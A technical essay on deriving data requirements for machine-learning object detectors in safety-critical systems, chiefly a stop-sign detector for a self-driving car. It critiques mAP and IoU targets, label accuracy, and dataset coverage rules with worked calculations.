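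Developers can reasonably use mAP to compare models. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 detectors in the same simulated self-driving car, each on 36 routes. Average precision on recorded data had a correlation of 0.805 with the overall driving score and 0.903 with the number of collisions. Calculating the recorded-data scores took about four minutes, while driving all the routes took three days per detector.

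These results support using mAP to rank candidates, but they can't justify a pass mark, because a high correlation doesn't establish that any of the 16 cars drove safely enough. The detectors also used lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) to locate other road users, rather than a camera to locate signs, and all the cars used the same planning software. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight, the correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, which agrees with the complaint in *Risk Ranked Recall*. *EPSM* (2025) similarly objects that mAP leaves out safety-relevant information such as the type and speed of objects.

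To choose between finished models, Paterson and colleagues propose plotting the candidates against SR1 and SR2 directly and picking the best trade-off. This is better than plotting mAP, as Hawkins does, because a single score per model can't show the trade-off between false positives and false negatives that Hawkins also looks for. A team that can measure SR1 and SR2 on its candidates can write those limits into the ML safety requirements and use mAP only as a development aid.

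### Box overlap and distance in metres

Both sources state that IoU is not a distance in metres. To validate the threshold, they propose calculating distances from video images and showing that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates SR3. For a single box, this would mean that failing the IoU limit implies a position error of more than 1.2 metres.

A safety argument has to show the converse, that whenever the position is wrong by more than 1.2 metres, the box fails the limit. Otherwise, dangerous errors could pass the test. Similarly, showing that every fire alarm is caused by a fire does not show that every fire sets off an alarm.

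The implication the sources propose fails even for sideways errors. Take a sign 0.75 metres wide and a predicted box of the right size, shifted d metres sideways. The IoU is (0.75 − d)/(0.75 + d), which is at least 0.5 only if d is 0.25 metres or less. A box 0.3 metres out fails the IoU limit but easily satisfies SR3. The IoU limit is much stricter than SR3 here, which does not harm safety.

Errors in distance are more serious. A system with a single camera can estimate the distance to a sign from the size of its box, since a sign looks half as wide at twice the distance. Suppose the sign is 80 metres away and the predicted box is centred correctly, but each side is only 71% of the correct length. The box has half the correct area, so its IoU is 0.5 and it passes, but the estimated distance is 113 metres. A box with sides 41% too long also passes, and gives a distance of 57 metres.

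To keep the error below 1.2 metres at 80 metres, the box size would have to be accurate to within 1.5%, which corresponds to an IoU of about 0.97. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the sign is about 16 pixels wide at that distance, so the permitted error is a quarter of a pixel. People probably could not label images that precisely. At 10 metres, an IoU of 0.8 would be enough, so the IoU limit that corresponds to 1.2 metres changes with distance. A car that must meet SR3 at 80 metres would need to get the distance from a map, another sensor or several frames together.

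Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) prove in *Unaligned but Safe* that if the IoU is at least α, a car can be sure of covering the labelled box by enlarging the predicted one by a factor of (2 − α)/α, keeping its centre fixed. No smaller factor is always enough, because the predicted box may lie inside the labelled one, against one edge, with the same height but only α times the width. With α = 0.5, the car would need to make the box three times as wide. If the planning software already keeps a fixed distance from every object, the enlargement can be smaller.

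This result is useful for objects that a car must not hit, but it concerns position within the image and gives no limit on distance. Tripling the size of the box would also reduce a distance estimated from its size to a third. The result applies only if every box meets the IoU limit, but a detector can reach a mAP of 0.90 with some boxes that do not. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) uses a more direct measure, the proportion of labelled boxes that lie wholly inside their predicted boxes.

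For SR3, the simplest solution is to measure the error in metres. One of the scores that Schreier and colleagues tested, the nuScenes Detection Score, counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre as seen from above, which they set at 1 metre. With this rule in place of an IoU limit and the score's other components switched off, the correlation with driving score was 0.82, compared with 0.80 for ordinary average precision. The gain is small, but a team could set the distance at 1.2 metres and test SR3 as written.

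### The conditions in MLR2

MLR2 requires the detector to satisfy the mAP of MLR1 over the features and ranges in a table, which is the same in both sources:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

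The wording does not specify whether the detector must reach 0.90 on all the conditions pooled, at each level of each feature, or in every combination of levels. Pooling can hide a serious weakness. If 90% of the frames are dry and the rest are in heavy rain, a detector that finds the sign in 97% of the dry frames can miss 23% of the signs in heavy rain and still reach 95% overall, the figure in SR1. A team that wants protection in heavy rain has to set a separate limit for it.

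The table describes its levels only in words, except for the glare angles and the percentages of obscuration. One engineer's "medium" fog may be another's "high", so the table needs measured quantities, such as visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres per hour. In Hawkins's robustness test, for example, the selected model keeps a mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5, but that scale comes from the software that adds haze to the images, and Hawkins doesn't relate it to the levels in the table. He also aims for the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but he gives no measurement of how well human drivers do.

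The table omits distance from the sign, although distance probably affects the detector as much as rain does. A sign that is 16 pixels wide at 80 metres would be about 125 pixels wide at 10 metres. A dataset of only close-up pictures could cover every row of the table.

### Deriving the target from a failure probability

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows every step of the derivation for an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image, and a simple rule then decides whether the results confirm a sign.

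The severity of a failure determines how often it may occur. The pilots remain responsible for seeing the sign, so a malfunctioning alert counts as a minor failure, which is usually limited to one per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can combine to cause the malfunction, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. After adjustment for flight length and the number of signs, the learned component's share is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed confirmation in 5,000.

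Given the taxiing speed, the braking, the pilot's reaction time and an 85-metre detection distance, the system can use 12 images. Pai treats each image as an independent trial with the same probability p of a miss. By the binomial formula, the probability of k misses is C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The rule confirms a sign if at least six of the 12 images contain a detection, so the component fails with seven or more misses.

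Adding up the probabilities for 7 to 12 misses gives the failure probability for any p. It reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that value the failure probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network must therefore have a recall of at least 0.9 in testing. This is the same number as in MLR1, but here it follows from the severity of the failure and a stated decision rule, so an engineer who changes the rule can recalculate it.

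Pai also calculates how much data the team needs to check the result. The measurement must be precise enough that a network with a measured error of 0.1 or less does not have a true error above 0.124. He sets the tolerance ε at 0.012, half the gap between those figures, and accepts a probability δ of one in 1,000 that the measurement is off by more than this. A standard inequality gives the sample size as ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), which comes to 26,393 independent samples. A dataset requirement could state this number and trace it back to the failure of the alert.

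Pai acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that errors on the 12 images are independent, since the images come from a single approach to one sign and resemble each other. He argues that the assumption is acceptable for writing requirements but not for checking them, because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. That is, the requirements meet the safety limit by construction, but the team must test the component on realistic sequences.

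The argument is not convincing for the per-image requirement on its own. Suppose the network misses every image of one sign in ten and no images of the other signs. It satisfies the limit of 0.1 per image but fails in 10% of taxi operations, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai's model assumes independent trials, which excludes the clustering that made SR1 inadequate. This network would fail his first requirement, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on whole taxi operations, so the team has to test that requirement directly. To show with 95% confidence that the network meets it, the team would need about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a failure. This figure comes from standard statistics, not from Pai.

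Pai leaves false positives out of the model, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic. He also leaves out robustness, but proposes including unusual and extreme inputs in the ODD from the start and dividing the permitted error between failures on those inputs and ordinary failures on new data. Under this proposal there would be no separate MLR2 with the same threshold as MLR1, and every failure in fog would count against the allowance of 0.124.

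### What to fix before writing data requirements

The stop-sign team can take Pai's sequence of steps and correct for clustering by putting a limit on whole signs. Before it writes any data requirements, it needs to settle the following:

- The frame rate and the rule by which the car confirms a sign. The team can then state the acceptable probability of missing a whole sign and calculate how many different signs the test data must contain.
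- The population of frames to which each percentage refers, including the share with no stop sign and the share in each kind of weather. Without this, nobody can say whether a dataset is a fair sample.
- Separate limits for missed signs, false detections and position errors, measured at the confidence setting that the car will use. If the team keeps mAP for comparing models, it should also write down the IoU limit and the method of calculation.
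- How the car works out its distance from a sign. If it uses the size of the box, small labelling errors become errors of many metres, and the accuracy requirement for labels has to be correspondingly strict. If it uses a map or lidar, the boxes can be much rougher.
- The levels of each condition in measured units, with distance from the sign among them, and whether the limits apply at each level or in each combination. This choice largely determines how many images the team has to collect.

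## Writing requirements for relevance and accuracy

Once the team has set its targets for the model, it can start writing data requirements. Relevance and accuracy are the easier properties to write requirements for, because a reviewer can mostly judge them one sample at a time. For example, a reviewer can tell from a single frame that a photograph was taken from a drone, or that a bounding box cuts off the corner of a sign.

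### Matching the vehicle's camera

Relevance requirements come from descriptions that engineers write before they collect any data. Hawkins separates the syntactic input space (image format and characteristics such as size and resolution) from the semantic input space (the operating conditions in the ODD). His first data requirement, DR1, comes from the description of the camera. It requires all images to be "sufficiently representative" of those that the vehicle's camera obtains in operation, including in camera type and mounting position.

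Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, requiring each sample to assume a sensor position representative of the one on the vehicle. They want to exclude very high or low viewpoints, such as aerial photographs. Under either wording, any reviewer would reject an aerial photograph, but two reviewers could disagree about footage from a lorry, whose camera may sit a metre higher than a car's.

To make DR1 testable, the team can replace "sufficiently representative" with measurable properties and a tolerance for each. The table does this for a hypothetical car camera with a focal length of about 900 pixels, so an object's width in the image, in pixels, is about 900 times its real width divided by its distance. All the values are illustrative, and none come from the sources.

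| Property | Vehicle's camera | Accepted in the dataset | Effect at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting height | 1.4 m | 1.3 to 1.5 m | A sign 20 m away moves 4.5 pixels up or down |
| Horizontal field of view | 94° | 92° to 96° | A 0.75 m sign at 80 m is 8.1 to 8.7 pixels wide |
| Resolution | 1,920 × 1,080 | The same, or higher and scaled down | None, since scaling down only discards detail |
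| Exposure time | 0.1 to 10 ms | 0.1 to 12 ms | In a turn of 10° per second, objects blur by 1.9 pixels instead of 1.6 |

A reviewer can check height and field of view once per recording, and a script can read the exposure time of each frame if the camera stores it. The team can use geometry to calculate how much an image changes at each limit. To find out how much change the detector tolerates, the team can shift, scale and blur test images by these amounts and count the extra missed signs.

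The right tolerance also depends on what the component does. Suppose another component estimates a pedestrian's distance from how low their feet appear in the image. If its training images came from a camera mounted 10 cm higher than the vehicle's, its estimates would be about 7% off, or 3.5 metres at 50 metres. To keep the error at 50 metres below 50 cm, the two camera heights would have to match to within about 1.4 cm.

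The resolution of the images the network receives is what matters. Paterson and colleagues note that full-size frames cause practical problems, so developers usually crop or scale them first. If the developers scale a 1,920-pixel frame down to 640, the distant sign shrinks from about 8 pixels to less than 3. A dataset could then match the camera's resolution and still give the network almost nothing to learn from at 80 metres.

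Hawkins also allows software that runs before the network to reject images that are too dark, too noisy, or show signs of sensor damage, and the vehicle can then move to a safe state. The team should apply the same rejection rule to the dataset. If it also discards murky images that the vehicle would accept, the detector will score better in testing than it performs on the road.

### Matching the roads

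DR2 comes from the ODD and limits the images to signs found on UK roads. Paterson and colleagues state only this limit, while Hawkins also refers to the Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016, which define the signs. A reviewer who is unsure about a sign can look it up there.

DR2 only excludes images, so a dataset of empty roads would satisfy it. A team also needs rules requiring certain content. Hawkins and colleagues suggest one in a note about pedestrian detection in Europe, where the images should include the kinds of road furniture found in the countries of deployment.

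DR2 also covers the signs but not the roads around them. Both sources obtained their images in Germany, where traffic drives on the right and most signs stand on the right. Removing the German signs that the UK does not use would leave the remaining signs usually on the wrong side of the picture for the UK. Mirroring the images would correct this but reverse the lettering on every stop sign. A German 50 sign also looks much like a British one but means kilometres per hour, so the label should record only the number, and the software that sets the speed should interpret it.

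### X-ray machines

Hawkins and colleagues derive a relevance requirement in the same way for a system that diagnoses patients from X-ray images in UK hospitals. Each sample must be representative of images from machines of types A, B and C, the types used there. The requirement is meant to exclude artefacts from image processing in machines used elsewhere. A network could learn to associate such an artefact with a disease if, for example, most of the ill patients in the dataset were X-rayed at one foreign clinic.

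This requirement is closer to being testable than DR1 because it names the machines. It would be better if each image had to come from a listed machine in a listed configuration, since Hawkins and colleagues warn elsewhere that different configurations of one device can perform differently. However, the stricter wording excludes images from a type D machine even if no one could tell them apart from the rest. A team short of data may prefer to allow type D images if someone shows that they are equivalent.

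### Reusing data from another sensor or country

Few teams can collect all their data with the sensor and in the setting that the deployed system will use. AMLAS permits developers to reuse existing data if they justify doing so in the data generation log and state their assumptions about its relevance. For a UK prognosis system built on data from US hospitals, Hawkins and colleagues want developers to explain how demographics, policies and equipment differ and how the differences affect the data. If non-medical staff collected scans on a machine outside the hospital, the developers need to argue that neither the surroundings nor the staff's inexperience affected the images. An existing dataset may also be suitable in one respect and weak in another. The JAAD pedestrian dataset, for example, has extensive labels and a wide range of poses but only a limited range of crossings.

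In each case, the developers list the differences and show that each one is harmless, or correct for it. The stop-sign sources justify using images from another camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. Identical resolution is a weak reason. Two cameras can both produce images 1,920 pixels wide, but if one has a 60-degree field of view and the other 94 degrees, a sign at 80 metres is 16 pixels wide in the first and 8 in the second. The team can correct for this by scaling the 60-degree camera's images down to 54% of their size. Enlarging the 94-degree camera's images would not work, because it adds no detail to an 8-pixel sign.

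When the differences between countries are too many or too subtle to list, the team can photograph some UK signs with the vehicle's own camera and compare the detector's miss rate on them with its miss rate on the German test images. By a standard statistical formula, the team would need about 430 different signs from each country for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10%. With far fewer signs, the team could find no difference even if one exists.

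The published example also reuses data indirectly. Its developers continue training a network previously used in an autonomous truck, because they consider driving scenes similar for both vehicles, and they record this choice in the model development log. DR1 applies to "all images used", but the images used to train the truck's network are not in any of the three datasets, so nobody would check them. If those images influence the finished model, the team should either extend DR1 to them or explain why continued training makes their origin unimportant.

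### What the box must contain

The accuracy requirement, DR3, is that every bounding box must contain the entire sign, even if part of it is obscured. It addresses the labels because people draw most of them by hand. Hawkins adds that errors become more likely as the labelling team grows and its members' practices diverge, which is a reason to write down the rule for obscured signs, the hardest case to judge.

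The safety requirements make this rule necessary. MLR2 covers signs that are up to 50% hidden, and the car must know where the sign is. Suppose a hedge covers the left half of a sign and a labeller boxes only the visible half. The box is half as wide as it should be, so a system that works out distance from width would place the sign at twice its real distance. If another labeller boxes the whole sign, the two boxes have an IoU of only 0.5. Labellers can usually follow DR3 because a stop sign has a fixed shape, so the visible part shows where the rest must be.

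DR3 sets no upper limit on box size, so a box around the whole frame would satisfy it. In an example about the model's output, Hawkins and colleagues require boxes around pedestrians to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. A team can apply the same limit to labels. A box 10% too large in each dimension has an IoU of 1/1.21, or about 0.83, with the correct one.

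### From a safety tolerance to a label tolerance

None of the sources calculates how precise the labels must be. The following calculations are illustrative and use the camera in the table. A 0.75-metre sign at 80 metres is 900 × 0.75 / 80 = 8.4 pixels wide, or about 8. If a labeller draws an 8-pixel square box one pixel too far right and one pixel too low, the box overlaps the true one in a 7 × 7 square, so the IoU is 49/(64 + 64 − 49) = 0.62. If the box is two pixels off in both directions, the IoU is 36/92 = 0.39.

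A two-pixel labelling error would therefore make a perfect detector fail an IoU limit of 0.5. Labelling and detection errors can also add up. If the label is one pixel off in one direction and the detector's box is one pixel off in the opposite direction, the boxes are offset by two pixels and the IoU is again 0.39, although with either error alone the IoU would have met the limit.

If a square box of width w is shifted d pixels both horizontally and vertically, the IoU stays at 0.5 or more as long as d is at most 0.18w. For an 8-pixel sign, this allows a combined error of about 1.5 pixels from the labeller and the detector in each direction. If one pixel is allowed for the detector's error, half a pixel is left for the labeller's. At 20 metres the sign is 34 pixels wide and the combined error can be about six pixels, so one labelling tolerance for all distances would be too strict nearby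 or too loose far away.

SR3, the requirement to locate a sign to within 1.2 metres, does not require precise labels for sideways position. One pixel at 80 metres corresponds to 9 cm sideways, so 1.2 metres is more than 13 pixels, which is wider than the sign. The need for precise labels comes from the scoring method, so a team that scores sideways position in metres can accept much rougher ones. This does not apply to distance estimated from the size of the box, as the earlier comparison of IoU and metres showed.

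The 10% limit is impractical for distant signs, since 10% of 8 pixels is less than a pixel. A labeller who leaves a one-pixel margin on each side can meet the limit only when the sign is at least 20 pixels wide, or within about 34 metres. A workable version of DR3 would require the box to contain the whole sign and extend past it on each side by at most one pixel or 5% of the sign's width, whichever is larger.

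### Marking a pedestrian's position

Hawkins and colleagues derive another labelling rule from a requirement to identify pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position. Their example rule is to record the extremity closest to the roadway, because labellers need to know which part of the body to mark. Without a rule, the choice of body part could use up most of the tolerance. If a walker's feet are 80 cm apart in mid-stride, the leading foot is 40 cm from the centre of the body, which leaves 10 cm for all other errors.

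The rule works for a person waiting at the kerb but doesn't address someone already in the middle of the road, and labellers could disagree about whether a pushchair counts as part of the person. Hawkins and colleagues state that an accuracy requirement must cover partially occluded objects, but their example doesn't specify how to label a person when a parked car hides the side nearest the road.

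The 50 cm tolerance can also be converted into pixels. In another AMLAS example, the component must locate pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. At that distance, one pixel corresponds to 5.6 cm sideways, so 50 cm is about 9 pixels. If labelling error may take up a fifth of the tolerance, labels must be accurate to within about 1.8 pixels, which is feasible.

Distance from the car is harder to label. On flat ground, in the image from a camera 1.4 metres up, the feet of a person 50 metres away appear about 25 pixels below the horizon, and an error of one pixel changes the distance by about 2 metres. Beyond 25 metres, a one-pixel error exceeds the 50 cm allowed. If labelling error may use only a fifth of that, the limit is 11 metres. Careful labelling can't solve this, so the data requirement should specify that distances come from lidar or a surveyed position, with the image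 used only for the bounding box.

### Evidence on label quality

Hawkins and colleagues support the need for accuracy requirements with a study of retinal photographs. They report that the same model made 30% fewer errors, in relative terms, when labels set by a majority vote of three retina specialists were replaced with labels the same specialists settled by adjudication. The original study, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), does not include the 30% figure in its text and did not compare training on the two kinds of label. It used adjudicated labels to tune and test the model and kept the existing labels for the 1.6 million training images.

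Krause and colleagues' results still support careful labelling. Specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and then discussed the images they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. They agreed that 210 of the test images showed moderate or worse disease. Each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26% of these cases, and the majority vote had missed 25 of them, or 12%. Voting helps when people make different mistakes, but several graders can make the same one. Krause and colleagues found that dust spots and lens artefacts resembling disease recurred across many images. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using agreement among at least three users as evidence that a label is accurate, but those users can also share a mistake.

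Poor labels can also hide an improvement. Krause and colleagues scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. When they increased the resolution of the input images, the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus labels, but by less than 0.01 against the majority labels. A developer with only the majority labels might have decided that the higher resolution wasn't worth using. Consensus labels make such choices more reliable, and a small set can be enough, since the tuning set in this study was only 0.22% of the size of the training set.

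For object detection, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four public datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Missing boxes were the most common error by far. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the original labels omitted 41.5% of the visible objects, compared with 11.6% after relabelling. In Cityscapes, also street scenes, the share fell from 11.1% to 3.8%. The researchers then scored existing detectors against both sets of labels, using average precision over several IoU limits:

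| Detector | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, original labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the ranking of detectors remains largely stable, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moves from last of these four to first. Part of the KITTI gap comes from labelling convention, because the original labellers deliberately left some regions unlabelled and the new count includes them. The comparison shows how labels affect a detector's score, but it doesn't show how much training on the new labels would improve the detector.

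These results show a gap in DR3, which sets requirements for existing boxes but does not require a box for every sign. Most of the missed objects were small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed, the missing boxes in KITTI fell from 57% of the original number of labels to 2.4%. With the camera in the table, a stop sign is less than 40 pixels high until the car is within 17 metres, so most of the 80 metres in SR1 is in the range where labellers are most likely to miss objects.

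If labellers miss stop signs in the test data, even a perfect detector can fail SR2, which allows false detections in fewer than 1% of sign-free frames. Suppose half of the test frames contain a stop sign and labellers overlook 3.8% of the signs, the rate in the relabelled Cityscapes. About 3.7% of the frames labelled sign-free would then contain a sign, and every correct detection in them would count as false. The team therefore needs another accuracy requirement that every stop sign at least 8 pixels wide has exactly one box. It should limit omissions to well below 1% of the frames labelled sign-free. Labellers can mark smaller signs as areas to ignore in training and scoring.

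Relabelling can make a dataset less accurate. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), several of the same researchers found that low-quality relabelling strategies introduced more errors than they removed. The cheapest strategy, which asked annotators only whether an object was a pedestrian, added several hundred errors. An accuracy requirement should therefore specify a minimum procedure for correcting labels as well as for creating them.

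Penquitt and colleagues did not measure how much people differ in where they draw a box, which would have required several independent boxes for each object. A team can measure this with little effort before it fixes a tolerance, by asking five labellers to box the same 200 distant signs. If their boxes typically differ by two pixels, labellers cannot meet a half-pixel tolerance by hand, and the team has to change the scoring rule or the camera. The exercise would also show whether particular people cause most of the errors, as *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) assumes when it attributes box errors to annotator fatigue. If so, reviewers should sample each labeller's work, including work from the end of long shifts.

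## Writing requirements for completeness and balance

A reviewer can check the camera and label of each image separately, but completeness and balance are properties of a whole dataset. Requirements for them therefore have to specify what to count and how many are enough. According to *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, turning a safety requirement about stop signs into a requirement on data coverage is challenging, and people rarely discuss it in a way that traces back to the safety of the system.

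The stop-sign example has one requirement for each property. DR5, on completeness, requires samples that represent "each viable combination of features" in the table attached to MLR2. DR4, on balance, requires an equal number of samples of each road sign.

To write a requirement like DR5, a team needs to:

- list the dimensions of variation;
- split each dimension into levels;
- exclude the combinations that cannot occur;
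- choose a rule for which of the remaining combinations the data must cover;
- set a minimum number of samples for each one.

DR5 leaves out the last step, so a single image of each combination would satisfy it.

### Dimensions and levels

The list of dimensions is limited by what its writers know, but a team can test it against ordinary driving. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) summarizes two measures of coverage proposed by De Gelder and colleagues. One is the share of the ODD that recorded driving scenarios cover, and the other is the share of the driving data that the catalogue of scenario categories covers. The stop-sign team could use the second measure by taking 1,000 random frames from ordinary driving and describing each with the six features in the table. A frame with snow on the sign would not fit, because the table has no feature for snow. If all 1,000 frames fit, the team could be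 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of frames fall outside the list, provided the frames come from separate places and times.

Many dimensions are continuous, so the team has to divide them into ranges. Hawkins and colleagues call this quantisation and want an argument for the levels chosen. The stop-sign table gives three levels for how much of the sign is hidden: none, 10% and 50%. Two people could assign a sign that is 30% hidden to different levels. Ranges such as "under 5%", "5% to under 30%" and "30% to 50%" would prevent this.

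Hawkins and colleagues also give an example of a requirement that is too weak because it sets a range without dividing it into bands. For a model that predicts the life expectancy of patients with liver failure, they suggest that the data include patients with bilirubin levels across the range 5.13 to 32.49. Two patients, one at each end, would arguably satisfy this. Requiring a minimum number of patients in each of five bands would be stricter. The range also seems to come from normal values, although patients with liver failure usually have higher levels, so a dataset could meet the requirement without including a typical patient.

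Levels that are too broad can hide differences that affect the model. The stop-sign table has one level for darkness, but another example from Hawkins and colleagues separates rural roads lit by headlights from urban roads with street lighting. A sign that reflects a car's headlights looks very different from one under a street lamp.

### Combinations that cannot occur

The stop-sign table has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. DR5 covers only the viable combinations, but neither source lists them.

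Suppose the team takes glare to mean glare from the sun and excludes combinations of glare with darkness or high fog, leaving 1,080 combinations. The darkness rule alone removes 432. If the headlights of oncoming cars dazzle the camera in much the same way as the sun, those 432 combinations do occur, but the dataset would lack them and nobody checking it against DR5 would notice. Each exclusion therefore needs a written reason.

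A combination that nobody has seen may still be possible. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) builds a grid of situations that a robot vehicle may encounter and assigns probabilities from tests, such as a 0.03 chance that a human appears. It excludes situations that did not occur in the tests and acknowledges that this may affect the completeness of the verification. A situation with a 0.1% chance of arising in each test run has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs. A team should therefore exclude combinations only for physical reasons, not because they are rare.

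### The cost of covering every combination

Paterson and colleagues define completeness as the presence of the features for all classes, so on a strict reading each kind of sign needs its own set of combinations. Hawkins describes a dataset of about 52,000 images in 43 classes. Neither source includes this calculation, but 1,728 combinations for each of 43 classes come to 74,304, more than the number of images. If every class had the same number of images, there would be about 1,209 of each sign, fewer than the 1,728 combinations needed for stop signs alone.

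In AMLAS's own, smaller example, Hawkins and colleagues divide time of day into seven levels, weather into seven and occlusion into eight, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. They accept that completeness is impossible for most practical systems, and ask for evidence of which areas are incomplete and why the gaps do not undermine the assurance of the model. This is more realistic than DR5, which makes no exception for combinations the team could not collect.

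The count grows quickly as a team refines its table. If the team adds four bands for distance from the sign, which the table omits, the count rises from 1,728 to 6,912.

One image of each combination of conditions is too few to show that the detector works there. If the detector's true success rate under some combination is below 95%, the probability that it detects n independent signs in a row is below 0.95ⁿ, which falls under 5% at n = 59. By this standard calculation, 59 detections without a miss show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, showing 90% takes 29 detections without a miss, and showing 99% takes 299. The samples must show different signs, not repeated frames of the same one.

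The team would need 101,952 samples to cover all 1,728 combinations, and the rule allows no misses. A detector that finds 99% of signs in every condition has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 samples without a miss, so it would probably fail in about 770 of the combinations. Allowing one miss would require 93 samples for each combination, or 160,704 in total. No team is likely to verify the detector separately in every combination, so MLR2 should specify which groups of conditions it applies to.

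These figures are for test data, and the team has to find the minimum count for training data by experiment. *A Variance-Based Analysis of Sample Complexity for Grid Coverage* (2025) reports an experiment in which models trained on larger samples made smaller errors, but the gains levelled off as the samples grew. The stop-sign team could train versions of the detector with 50, 100, 200 and 400 signs in heavy rain, and set the minimum at the count where the miss rate in heavy rain stops falling.

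### Cheaper coverage rules

Engineers can choose a coverage rule that requires fewer combinations. The best known is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of levels from two different features to appear somewhere in the data. For example, at least one image must show heavy rain together with a damaged sign, whatever the other conditions are. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters under one of its machine-learning objectives.

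The minimum for the stop-sign table is 16 images, because rain and fog alone have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels and each image can show only one pair. The comparison table shows this rule alongside others, before any exclusions. All its figures follow from the stop-sign table, and its image counts are lower bounds, so a real dataset might need more.

| Rule | Items to cover | Fewest images, one per item | Fewest images, 59 per item |
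|---|---|---|---|
| Every level of each feature | 21 | 4 | 236 |
| Every pair of levels | 183 | 16 | 944 |
| Every set of three levels | 847 | 64 | 3,776 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 1,728 | 101,952 |

Pairwise coverage needs few images because it leaves out most interactions of three or more conditions. Both stop-sign sources describe fog combined with obscured images in low light as particularly challenging. Pairwise coverage ensures that the data contain fog with obscuration, fog with darkness, and obscuration with darkness, but it does not ensure that any image contains all three. Each image contains 20 sets of three levels, so 16 images can contain at most 320 of the 847 such sets.

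The larger counts also support a weaker claim under pairwise coverage. If the detector finds 59 signs out of 59 in heavy rain and darkness, the team can claim 95% detection for that pair of conditions over the mixture of fog, glare, obscuration and damage in those images. It cannot claim 95% detection when the sign is also half hidden, because only about 20 of the 59 images would show that.

A practical compromise is to require every viable pair and to set separate minimum counts for larger combinations that experts consider dangerous. The team still depends on the experts to think of these combinations, but it needs far fewer images than DR5 would require.

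### Faults in the camera

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of counting to the condition of the camera. Situation coverage measures how many of the situations a system may face appear in its tests. The paper uses this measure to write requirements instead of tests.

They start from an existing list of 30 factors that degrade images from car cameras. They exclude factors that affect only the frame rate or the number of dropped frames, since these do not change what the images look like. The resulting table has 22 factors in five types:

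- differences between individual cameras, such as misaligned lenses;
- changes over time, such as ageing electronics;
- usage, such as scratches and dirt;
- the environment, such as extreme temperature;
- interactions with the rest of the car, such as distortion by the windscreen.

Each factor has two or three states. Shahbeigi and colleagues combine the states within each type and remove combinations that conflict with known dependencies, which leaves grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. Each row describes one set of conditions in which a performance requirement must hold. Their example is the requirement to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away.

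The five grids have 252 rows in total. Combining factors across types as well would have produced about 81 million rows. However, no row in the five grids contains, for example, a scratched lens in low light, because scratches are in the usage grid and low light is in the environment grid. Pairwise coverage of all 22 factors would include that pair. The minimum would be nine samples, since no factor has more than three states, though a real set would probably need a few more.

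Dependencies between factors shrank only one of the five grids. The other four have as many rows as there are possible combinations of their states. The usage grid has 108 rows instead of 144, which is what remains if the only rule is that a vehicle impact always misplaces the sensor. The table of factors also links lens scratches to obstructions, and dynamic settings to misplacement, but one row of the published grid has a scratch without an obstruction, and another has dynamic settings without misplacement. The links probably mean that the factors often occur together, which is not a reason to exclude cases where they do not.

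The definitions of the states cause another problem. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest that a "low" lens scratch is one the AI can tolerate and a "high" scratch is one that impairs object detection. The last row of the usage grid has a high scratch, so under the corresponding requirement, the detector would have to perform correctly with a scratch that, by definition, stops it from doing so. The levels should depend on something engineers can measure on the lens, such as the area of the scratch.

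In this position paper, Shahbeigi and colleagues did not train or test a model, only assumed that they had consulted experts, and left the choice of the most critical rows to future work. Their results are the sizes of the grids, which do not show whether data covering the 252 rows would make a detector more reliable. A data engineer can still use the table of factors, because the stop-sign table contains no camera faults.

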